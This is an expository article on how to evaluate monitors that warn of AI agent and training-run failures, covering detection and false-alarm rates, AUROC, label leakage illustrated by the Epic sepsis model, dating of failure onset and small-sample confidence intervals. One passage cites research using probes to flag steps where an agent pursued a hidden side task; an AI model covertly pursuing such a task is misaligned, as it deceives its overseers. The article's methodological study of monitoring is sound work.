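# Evaluating monitors that warn of AI failures: sample size, comparison groups and prediction windows

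## What a failure monitor does and how its accuracy is measured

A failure monitor is a procedure that checks an AI system's activity during a run and raises an alarm when it finds signs of failure. A run is one complete attempt by an AI agent at a task, or one complete training of a model. The alarm lets someone act before the run ends, for instance by stopping it to save computing costs or by handing the task to a person. To test a monitor, an evaluator collects runs that failed and runs that did not, and counts how often the alarm went off in each group.

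A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. It receives an issue, such as a bug report, then opens files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch. A test suite decides whether the patch resolves the issue. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 runs of such agents. Its main decision point is when a run's transcript passes 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the main collection, the agent had already run a test in 88% of the runs still active at that point and had edited code in 33%. A monitor consulted then has to predict whether the final patch will be right using only the transcript so far.

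Training a large model poses the same problem on a larger scale. Developers watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, which should fall as training goes on. Sometimes the loss jumps and does not come back down, which is called divergence. Runs with the same settings can end differently. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged. Frontier training typically occupies thousands of processors for weeks to months, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), so a few hours of warning can be worth a lot of money.

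### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors apply rules to logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives the rule used to monitor the training of the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. Every 30 minutes, a program reads the last 35 minutes of loss values. If it finds ten consecutive training steps in which every loss exceeds 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2, it returns the run to a saved checkpoint. A looser test, on five steps with limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies an engineer. Such a rule takes little compute and anyone can check it, but its limits are absolute loss values, so the developers have to reset them whenever the run's normal range shifts.

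Anomaly detectors learn only from successful runs, so they need no examples of failure. The score measures how far a new run departs from the pattern of those runs. DeepLog, for example, learns to predict the next event in a log and gives a high score when it had assigned low probability to the events that follow. Such detectors can raise false alarms on unusual runs that succeed and miss failures that resemble successful runs.

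Trained predictors learn from both failed and successful runs. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict whether a coding run would fail, given the issue text and the agent's last eight steps. Simpler predictors use summary statistics of a loss curve or counts of the agent's actions.

A probe reads the monitored model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. The basic version, a linear probe, is a logistic regression on those numbers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used probes to flag the steps at which an agent was pursuing a hidden side task. Probes take little compute to run but require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually do not have.

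Finally, a second language model can serve as a judge. It reads the transcript up to the current step and returns a number. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, compared their probes with judges prompted to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A judge needs no training on past failures, but it may require a call to a large model at every step.

No kind of monitor is best everywhere. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds on four collections of agent runs, with each threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. Its trained predictor caught between 56% and 93% of the failed runs, depending on the collection, while the anomaly detectors DeepLog and LogBERT caught between 8% and 56%. A language-model judge without special training ranked risky moments far worse than the trained predictor did. On training runs, language models did nearly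 as well as trained predictors. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, allowing each monitor one false alarm per five healthy runs. A loss-spike rule caught 17% of the failures, the best language model 36%, and boosted trees (a standard statistical learner, here fitted to curve statistics) 41%. Another rule caught 51%, but it used the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures.

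### Detecting a failure and predicting one

The K2-Horizon rule detects a failure only after it has begun, because it requires ten losses in a row to be too high. Its benefit is a quick return to a good checkpoint. Predicting a failure requires a sign that appears before it begins. The K2-Horizon developers looked for one in the gradient norm, which measures how large a change each training step calls for. Within the last ten steps before a loss spike, a one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of the norm was associated with nearly double the odds of a spike. Between 11 and 100 steps before, it added no measurable predictive value. The developers did not count even the ten-step signal as an independent warning, because a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike.

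Other work has found earlier signs, but the evidence is thin so far. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability* reports one run, with a deliberately injected fault, in which internal measurements left their normal range about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, a rule with three fixed conditions flagged three collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The researchers had set the rule's limits using four other collapses, so these three were a separate test, but a small one.

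A high detection score does not show whether a monitor warns early. One of the anomaly detectors that Huang and colleagues tested raised an alarm on every failed run in three of their four collections, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left by then. Stopping a run that late saves almost nothing, so evaluators also report lead time, the interval between the first valid alarm and the failure.

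### The basic measures, worked on an invented pilot study

Most monitors produce a risk score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more healthy runs. Developers commonly fix the acceptable share of false alarms, which then determines how many failures the monitor catches. Wang and colleagues set this share at 5%, 10% and 25% for different uses of the same monitor.

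In a hypothetical pilot study, a team tests its monitor at one threshold on 10 failed runs and 10 healthy runs. The monitor flags 9 of the failed runs and 1 of the healthy runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy runs | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Pilot study | Other names |
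|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged failed runs ÷ all failed runs | 9/10 = 90% | sensitivity, recall |
| False-alarm rate (per run) | flagged healthy runs ÷ all healthy runs | 1/10 = 10% | false-positive rate |
| Precision | flagged failed runs ÷ all flagged runs | 9/10 = 90% | positive predictive value |
| Prevalence | failed runs ÷ all runs | 10/20 = 50% | base rate |

The detection rate uses only the failed runs, and the false-alarm rate uses only the healthy ones. Precision uses both, so it depends on how many runs of each kind the team collected. Here the team set the prevalence of failures at 50% by collecting ten of each, and the 90% precision would drop wherever failures are rarer. The 90% detection rate also has a wide margin of error because it is based on only ten failures.

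Zhao and colleagues' boosted trees flagged 41 of the 100 failed training runs and 41 of the 200 healthy ones, a false alarm rate of 20.5%. The trees' precision in that sample was therefore 50%, so an engineer who stopped every flagged run would have stopped one healthy run for each failing one.

All these figures are measured at a single threshold. To judge the risk scores across all thresholds, researchers mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy run, with ties counting half. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

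If each run in the pilot study scores 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, the AUROC can be calculated by comparing every failed run with every healthy run. Ten failed and ten healthy runs form 100 pairs. The failed run scores higher in 9 × 9 = 81 pairs and lower in one. The remaining 18 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that published failure predictors for agents often reach an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. The meaning of such a figure depends heavily on which pairs of failing and healthy runs are compared. Failures in training runs are harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the two strongest language models they tested when the failure was 2% of the training budget away, and 0.61 to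 0.67 when it was 10% away. A value of 0.73 means that the monitor gives the failing run the higher risk score in nearly three of every four pairs. An operator cannot tell from this value where to set the threshold, or how many healthy runs a given threshold will stop.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises a different plot, precision against detection rate. Researchers often prefer it when failures are rare, because false alarms then noticeably lower precision. A monitor that scores at random gets an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so the same value can be excellent in one data set and worthless in another. In Huang and colleagues' results on WebArena, a collection of web-browsing tasks, LogBERT reached an AUPRC of 0.795 at predicting whether a run would eventually fail. Random scores would have done as well, because 80.5% of the moments it had to score came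 from runs that did fail.

### Steps, runs and hours

A monitor usually produces a new score at every step of a run, so an evaluator can count either each step or each run as one case. Huang and colleagues compute the AUPRC over steps, and detection and false-alarm rates over runs. The prevalence depends on which unit is counted and, for steps, on which ones count as positive. In their test set for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of conversational agents, 365 of the 1,083 runs (34%) failed. The same runs contain 16,851 steps, of which 43% belong to runs that eventually failed. This share is higher than 34% because the failed runs were longer on average. If only steps within three steps of a failed run's end count as positive, the prevalence falls to 8.7%.

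Scoring by step also gives long runs more weight, since a run of 60 steps counts six times as much as a run of 10. And it gives a monitor credit for every correct flag after the first, though later flags don't help an operator who stops the run at the first alarm.

A false-alarm rate that seems harmless per step can be serious per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the steps in healthy runs, and these errors are independent, a healthy run of 30 steps has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰), and a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be correlated, so the real figures will usually be lower, but the rate per step is still a poor guide to how many healthy runs an operator would lose. Wang and colleagues' monitor therefore stops a run only after a set number of risky steps, either in total or in a row, and they count false alarms by the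 run.

A false-alarm rate per run is of little use when there is only one run and it lasts for months, because the rate can only be 0% or 100%. For systems that operate continuously, false alarms per hour or per fixed amount of work are more useful. Suppose each healthy run in the invented pilot study lasts five hours, the monitor scores it every six minutes, and the single false alarm covers a single reading. The same false alarm then gives a rate of 0.2% per reading (1 in 500), 10% per run, or 0.02 per hour (1 in 50 hours). At that hourly rate, a 90-day training run would have about 43 false alarms.

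Counting failures requires a rule for what counts as one. The K2-Horizon developers treat a loss spike as a single episode, from the first abnormal step until the loss has stayed near normal for three steps, so a spike that lasts 150 steps counts as one failure. In the first phase of the largest model's training, they found 83 episodes on the path that led to the finished model. They found another 184 on stretches that they later discarded and trained again, and some of these were repeats of the same problem at nearly the same step. A monitor in that phase therefore had either 83 or 267 failures to catch, depending on whether the discarded stretches are included.

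An evaluator therefore has to make several decisions before reporting a figure like the pilot study's 90%. The evaluator must define what counts as a failure and when it began, and decide how many failed runs are enough to support a conclusion. The choice of healthy runs also matters, because a failed run on a hard task is easy to tell from a successful run on an easy one. The evaluator must also set an alarm threshold and a prediction window, which is the period after an alarm within which a failure must follow for the alarm to count as correct. Each of these decisions can change the result substantially, and an evaluator who makes them after looking at the outcomes can often find a combination that makes the monitor look better than it is.

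## Deciding what counts as a failure and when it began

The pilot study's 90% detection rate is valid only if the 20 runs were correctly labeled as failed or healthy. If the monitor influences those labels, the test measures only the monitor's agreement with itself. The evaluator therefore has to define failure, label every run and date every failure without the monitor's scores and, as far as possible, without the monitor's input signals.

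Deciding what counts as a failure and when it began can go wrong in four ways. The label can be wrong. The label can draw on the same signal as the monitor, so that the two agree even when both are wrong. The monitor's inputs can include someone's reaction to the failure, such as an engineer's repair. Or the recorded start of the failure can be later than the real one, so that a monitor that detects an existing failure appears to predict it.

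### Errors in automatic graders

Most agent benchmarks use a program to label runs. The grader in τ-bench, an earlier version of the τ²-Bench mentioned above, compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a reference solution would have produced. To produce the reference version, it resets the database and carries out the reference steps there. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the grader never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect results in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's software read it again after each session had ended, so it was checking the reference solution against itself. The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database lowered the rate to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

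Labeling errors on this scale would badly distort the evaluation of a monitor. The correction raises the number of failed runs from about 246 to about 1,490, so most of the real failures had been counted as successes. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of real failures and 10% of real successes. Under the faulty labels, its false-alarm rate would appear to be 31% instead of 10%, because about 1,240 real failures would be labeled as successes and the monitor would correctly flag most of them.

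Here the bad labels make a good monitor look poor. Random labelling errors usually do the same, because they reduce the measured difference between the two groups. Labelling errors make a monitor look better than it is only when it makes the same mistakes as the grader.

It is hard to say how common such faults are. Chen's case came from combining one benchmark with one outside program. Chen also cites Gao and Zhou's audit of 300 runs on τ³-bench's retail tasks, which found 24 runs where the grader's verdict conflicted with the recorded actions. The basic checks take little effort. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and grading the same run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged. A set of eight such checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that Chen planted in graders.

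### Labels that share a signal with the monitor

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of training monitors, the best-scoring rule was based on the same signal as many of the labels. When monitoring agents, this overlap is more likely to come from using similar language models as the monitor and the labeller.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in transcripts of coding runs. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave identical answers on 52 of 57 transcripts. An evaluator who used one model's labels to test the other would conclude that it was excellent at finding mistakes. The researchers also had an independent measure of where each run went wrong, based on the steps at which the agent's chances of success fell. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, ranked first for agreement with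 other models' labels but only fourth for finding those steps.

A monitor's inputs can legitimately overlap with the failure criterion. For example, a rule for catching loss spikes has to use the loss. The overlap becomes a problem when the monitor gets credit for a warning based on the criterion at or after the moment the run meets it. An evaluator can check for this by discarding every score from that moment on, or by removing the shared signal from the inputs, and then measuring how much accuracy remains.

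### Reactions among the inputs: the Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health-records company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

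In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics by clinicians. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a similar pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies.

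Singh attributed the gap to the labels, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh and Epic disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, but Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

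The model's inputs also included antibiotics. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise, and an evaluation could count that rise as a correct prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the accuracy came from such scores. They computed the results three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the late scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

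| Scores included | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the precision is about equal to the prevalence, so a hospital would have found about as many future sepsis cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

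Part of this drop occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, and the difference between the two falls roughly indicates how much the Epic model relied on what doctors had already done. Epic responded, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had studied the model under different workflows and published evidence of benefits to patients.

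Transcripts of AI agents also contain reactions to failure, such as a user complaining, a supervising program retrying a step, or the agent remarking that its fix has not worked. In a training run, an engineer may lower the learning rate after noticing trouble. A monitor that reads these reactions can score very well by detecting only problems that have already been noticed. Evaluators can apply the remedy Kamran and colleagues used by finding the first reaction in each failed run and counting only the monitor's scores before it.

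Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own records, and it defines sepsis by the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and still 0.80 to 0.90 when the onset was moved earlier, to the clinicians' first relevant order. The new model thus appears to give real warning, a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

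The new figures also have weaknesses. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy. The alerts were also live during the test, and an alert can prompt the orders that later lead to the patient being labeled septic. Wong and colleagues point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They also left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using such early scores. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases, so detecting 60% of the rest means detecting about 42% of all cases.

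A hospital can avoid the influence of live alerts by running the model silently, with its scores stored where clinicians cannot see them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this with the new model for 198,494 encounters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it was 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test. The new model's scores may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions, though much less than the original model's did.

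### Failures dated too late

Even when a label correctly identifies a failure, it can give the wrong start time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the official Sepsis-3 onset. An alert three hours before that onset would count as a prediction, but it would come four hours after the clinicians, on average, wanted to start treatment.

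Some evaluations also count alerts raised after the onset as successes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the original model in two emergency departments. The model raised an alert at some point in 41% of the sepsis cases, but in half of those the alert came after sepsis had begun.

Researchers usually date an AI agent's failure by having a person or a language model read the transcript and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues tested whether the marked step is where the agent lost its chance of success. They took a failed run of a coding agent, restored the files and environment to their state after a given step, and let the same agent continue from there, usually between 8 and 32 times. The share of these continuations that solved the task estimates the agent's chance of success at that step. In a failed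 run, this chance starts at the agent's normal pass rate for the task and ends at zero. In one run, it fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

The researchers did this for 47 failed runs of one agent and 60 of a weaker one, with more than 300 continuations per run. The chance of success did not fall at the step marked by the four language-model judges for 66% of the labels for the first agent and 63% for the second. Of the first agent's 162 labels, 67 came before the largest fall, only 7 coincided with it, and 88 came after it. For 43 of those 88, the run was already past its point of no return, the step from which the chance of success reliably stays below 15%.

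The 66% is noisy, because many of the estimates rest on only 16 continuations on each side of a step, and small falls can be missed with so few. Large falls would rarely be missed: in the simplest version of my calculation, a true fall from 50% to 20% would look like no fall about one time in twenty. Of the 95 different steps tested for the first agent, only 4 showed a fall of 20 percentage points or more.

 

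These errors change the lead time, which is counted back from the step assigned to the failure. In a hypothetical run of 60 steps, the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis at step 17 and passes the point of no return at step 23. These positions follow the medians for the first agent, whose largest fall came 28% of the way through a run, with the point of no return six steps later. The monitor raises its alarm at step 25. A test fails at step 30, where a judge marks the mistake, and the run ends at step 60.

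| Event used to date the failure | Step | Lead time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End of the run | 60 | 35 steps |
| Judge's label | 30 | 5 steps |
| Point of no return | 23 | 2 steps too late |
| Largest fall in the chance of success | 17 | 8 steps too late |

The alarm still saves 35 steps of computing, but it comes too late for the agent to recover unaided. Labels placed too early cause the opposite error. If the judge had marked step 10 and the agent's chances of success had not dropped until step 40, the same alarm would count as late even though it left 15 steps to act.

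Shen and colleagues also estimated that restarting the first agent's runs at the steps the judges marked would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. Restarting at points chosen from the measured curves would raise it from 44% to 57%, on the favourable assumption that nobody restarts a run that was going to succeed.

Many failures have no single starting point. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. When the researchers simulated repeats of their procedure, only 28% identified the exact step with the largest fall. They consider the point of no return more dependable, but measuring it takes substantial resources and requires exact replay, which worked for about three-quarters of the runs. It also depends on the step limit, since an agent with few steps left may fail for lack of time. For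 most evaluations, the practical choice is to report lead time to the end of the run, which is certain, and to measure the point of no return on a sample of failures.

### How bad a result has to be

When results are scores, evaluators have to decide how low a score counts as failure. The threshold could be any drop below the normal score, a drop to half of it (a rule researchers have used for self-improving agents), or a total loss. Pass-or-fail grading involves the same decision, less visibly, because a patch that breaks one required test gets the same label as an empty patch.

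In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, an agent that normally scores 80 reaches its normal score in 60 runs, falls slightly short in 20, scores below 40 but above zero in 12, and scores zero in 8. The monitor flags 3, 4, 9 and 7 runs in these groups, respectively, for a total of 23.

| Definition of failure | Failed runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate (per run) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
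| Any loss | 40 | 20/40 = 50% | 3/60 = 5% | 20/23 = 87% |
| Below half the normal score | 20 | 16/20 = 80% | 7/80 = 9% | 16/23 = 70% |
| Total loss | 8 | 7/8 = 88% | 16/92 = 17% | 7/23 = 30% |

The alarms are the same in every row. An evaluator who chose a row after seeing the results could report either 87% precision or 88% detection. Dropping the 20 runs with small losses as "ambiguous" would make the monitor look even better, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, but an operator cannot drop those runs because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

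The safeguard is to fix one main definition before seeing any results and then repeat the analysis under the other definitions (a sensitivity analysis). Dutta and colleagues did this for the rebuilt Epic model, using Sepsis-3 and two other definitions: SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge the quality of hospital care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track cases.

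| Definition | Cases | AUROC | AUPRC | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.4 hours |

The model separates patients fairly well under all three definitions of sepsis, but its median lead time varies threefold between them, so claims about how much warning it gives are less certain. The best definition for the model also depends on the measure. AUROC is highest under SEP-1. AUPRC is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more than twice as many cases.

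### Labelling without knowing the answer

Labellers, whether people or language models, should not see the monitor's output, because seeing an alarm at step 25 makes them more likely to find a mistake there. Knowing that a run failed has a similar effect, since almost any transcript contains something that looks like an error in hindsight.

Shen and colleagues guarded against both. A software engineer and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 40 transcripts in random order, seeing only the task and the steps. Ten came from successful runs, to catch labellers who find mistakes everywhere. The engineer marked a mistake in one of these ten, and Claude marked none. The two newest OpenAI judges, given a standard prompt, each marked mistakes in eight of the same ten and in all ten successful runs of the weaker agent.

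Blinding removes one source of bias but does not make the labels accurate. The researchers could check 10 of the engineer's labels and 12 of Claude's. The chance of success did not fall at 5 of the engineer's 10 or at 9 of Claude's 12. The two labellers agreed on only 15 of the 30 failed runs. When labellers disagree this often, an evaluator should compute the lead time separately from each labeller's onset times and report both results.

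## How much a small number of failures can show

Even with sound labels, a study can estimate a detection rate only from the failures that the monitor had a chance to catch. The size of the logs matters much less. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested a monitor on an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent took 6,883 actions across 361 tasks, but only 71 of the tasks ended in failure. The monitor caught 30 of those, or 42%. The thousands of actions gave it more to read in each run, but they are not thousands of tests of whether it catches failures. With 71 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 31% to 55%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.)

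### Exact intervals for a detection rate

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. In the invented pilot study, the monitor caught 9 of 10 failures. The lower limit is the detection rate at which a monitor would catch 9 or more out of 10 only 2.5% of the time. If *p* is that rate, then 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 55%. The upper limit is the rate at which a monitor would catch 9 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 and *p* = 99.7%. A monitor that caught 90% of failures in the pilot could therefore miss 45% of failures in the long run. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 10 healthy runs, and the same method gives a false-alarm rate between 0.3% and 45%.

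The next table shows how the interval narrows as failures accumulate. Suppose a team will deploy the monitor only if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the monitor catches more than 80% of failures. The last column gives the probability that the test will show this if the true rate is 90%.

| Failures in the test | Exact 95% interval if the monitor catches 90% of them | Chance of showing a rate above 80% when the true rate is 90% |
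|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% to 99.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 68% to 99% | 12% |
| 50 | 78% to 97% | 62% |
| 100 | 82% to 95% | 88% |
| 200 | 85% to 94% | 99% |

Ten failures are too few to show that a monitor catches more than 80% of failures, even if it catches all ten, because a monitor with a true catch rate of 80% would do so 11% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval around the catch rate requires about four times as many failures.

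Breaking results down by category soon leaves groups too small to interpret. Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught both failures on email tasks and neither of the two on media-player tasks. The exact intervals for these detection rates are 16% to 100% and 0% to 84%, so the four runs cannot show that the monitor does better on email. Similarly, the rule in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* flagged all three collapses, but its true detection rate could be as low as 29%.

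### When a monitor raises no false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises no alarm in *n* healthy runs. If its true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs, the bound is 13.9%. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports the same figure for a different event. Jain and Vedam gave a coding agent up to 60 model calls instead of 30, and none of 20 attempts reached its first correct solution in the extra calls. They concluded that late solutions could still occur in up to 13.9% of attempts.

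The bound is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This gives 15% for 20 runs and 3% for 100. A team needs 59 healthy runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning puts the upper bound on false alarms per hour at 3 divided by the number of alarm-free hours, provided that false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. A monitor that raised no alarms in 100 healthy hours could still raise up to 0.03 false alarms an hour, or about 65 over a 90-day training run.

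These numbers apply to a single claim. A study that makes many claims needs a stricter standard for each, or some will be wrong by chance. Jain and Vedam planned 156 comparisons, each between two success rates, and divided the 5% error allowance among all the interval limits. Under that rule, showing that one rate is below 10% takes 90 attempts without an event, compared with 29 for a single claim. They had five attempts for each combination of task and model, and in their audit of restart decisions they certified none of the 103 comparisons that had data on both sides.

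### Normal approximations and Bayesian intervals

Many evaluations compute a simpler interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent observations follow a nearly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. They discuss benchmark scores, but a detection rate is the same kind of proportion.

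| Method | 9 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 caught | 90 of 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% | 84% to 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55% to 99.7% | 69% to 100% | 82% to 95% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% | 83% to 94% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 59% to 98% | 72% to 99.8% | 83% to 94% |

With 10 failures, the normal approximation gives an upper limit above 100% for one result and an interval of zero width for another. The Wilson interval also uses a normal distribution, but it avoids both faults by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. With 100 failures, the methods nearly agree.

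Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates at random, simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data, also fell short of 95% on small samples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

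They accept that the normal approximation works on large samples, but point out that nobody can say in advance how large is enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to run. They also prefer Wilson and Bayesian intervals to Clopper-Pearson, which is wider than necessary. The extra width is arguably worth having for a monitor that people will rely on for safety, because Clopper-Pearson has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Wilson and Bayesian intervals have about 95% coverage on average and can fall below that for particular rates.

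A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which detection rates seemed plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 9 detections and 1 miss, this prior is updated to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 9 and 1 + 1. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is how most readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval.

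The approach also works for questions that lack simple formulas. If one monitor catches 9 of 10 failures and another catches 6 of a different 10, uniform priors give a 93% probability that the first has the higher detection rate. Bowyer and colleagues provide similar methods for two systems tested on the same cases, for clustered cases, and for measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate.

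The main objection is that the prior strongly affects the interval when failures are few. Someone who expected a detection rate near 50%, as firmly as if they had already seen five detections and five misses, would get an interval of 49% to 87% from the same 9 of 10. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their main simulations from a uniform distribution, which somewhat favours the uniform prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. An evaluator can report the uniform-prior interval with the raw counts, so that readers with other expectations can calculate their own.

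### The margin of error of an AUROC

With 10 failures and 1,000 healthy runs, an AUROC rests on 10,000 pairs, but these are far from independent, since each failing run appears in 1,000 of them. A widely used approximation, due to Hanley and McNeil, allows for this. For an AUROC of *A* measured on *m* failing and *n* healthy runs, the squared standard error is

SE² = *A*(1 − *A*)/(*mn*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − *A*)/(2 − *A*) + (*n* − 1)*A*/(1 + *A*)]

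| Failing runs | Healthy runs | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 |

Adding 990 healthy runs reduces the standard error by only about a tenth, because having only 10 failures limits the precision. Adding 90 failed and 90 healthy runs reduces it by more than two-thirds.

Kumar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.828 on 71 failures and 290 successes. The formula gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.89 for this result, and their bootstrap interval was almost the same, at 0.78 to 0.88. The monitor scored 0.026 higher than counting the agent's output tokens, but with a margin this wide the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the formula nor the bootstrap is reliable when a monitor perfectly separates failures from successes in a small sample, because both then give a standard error of zero.

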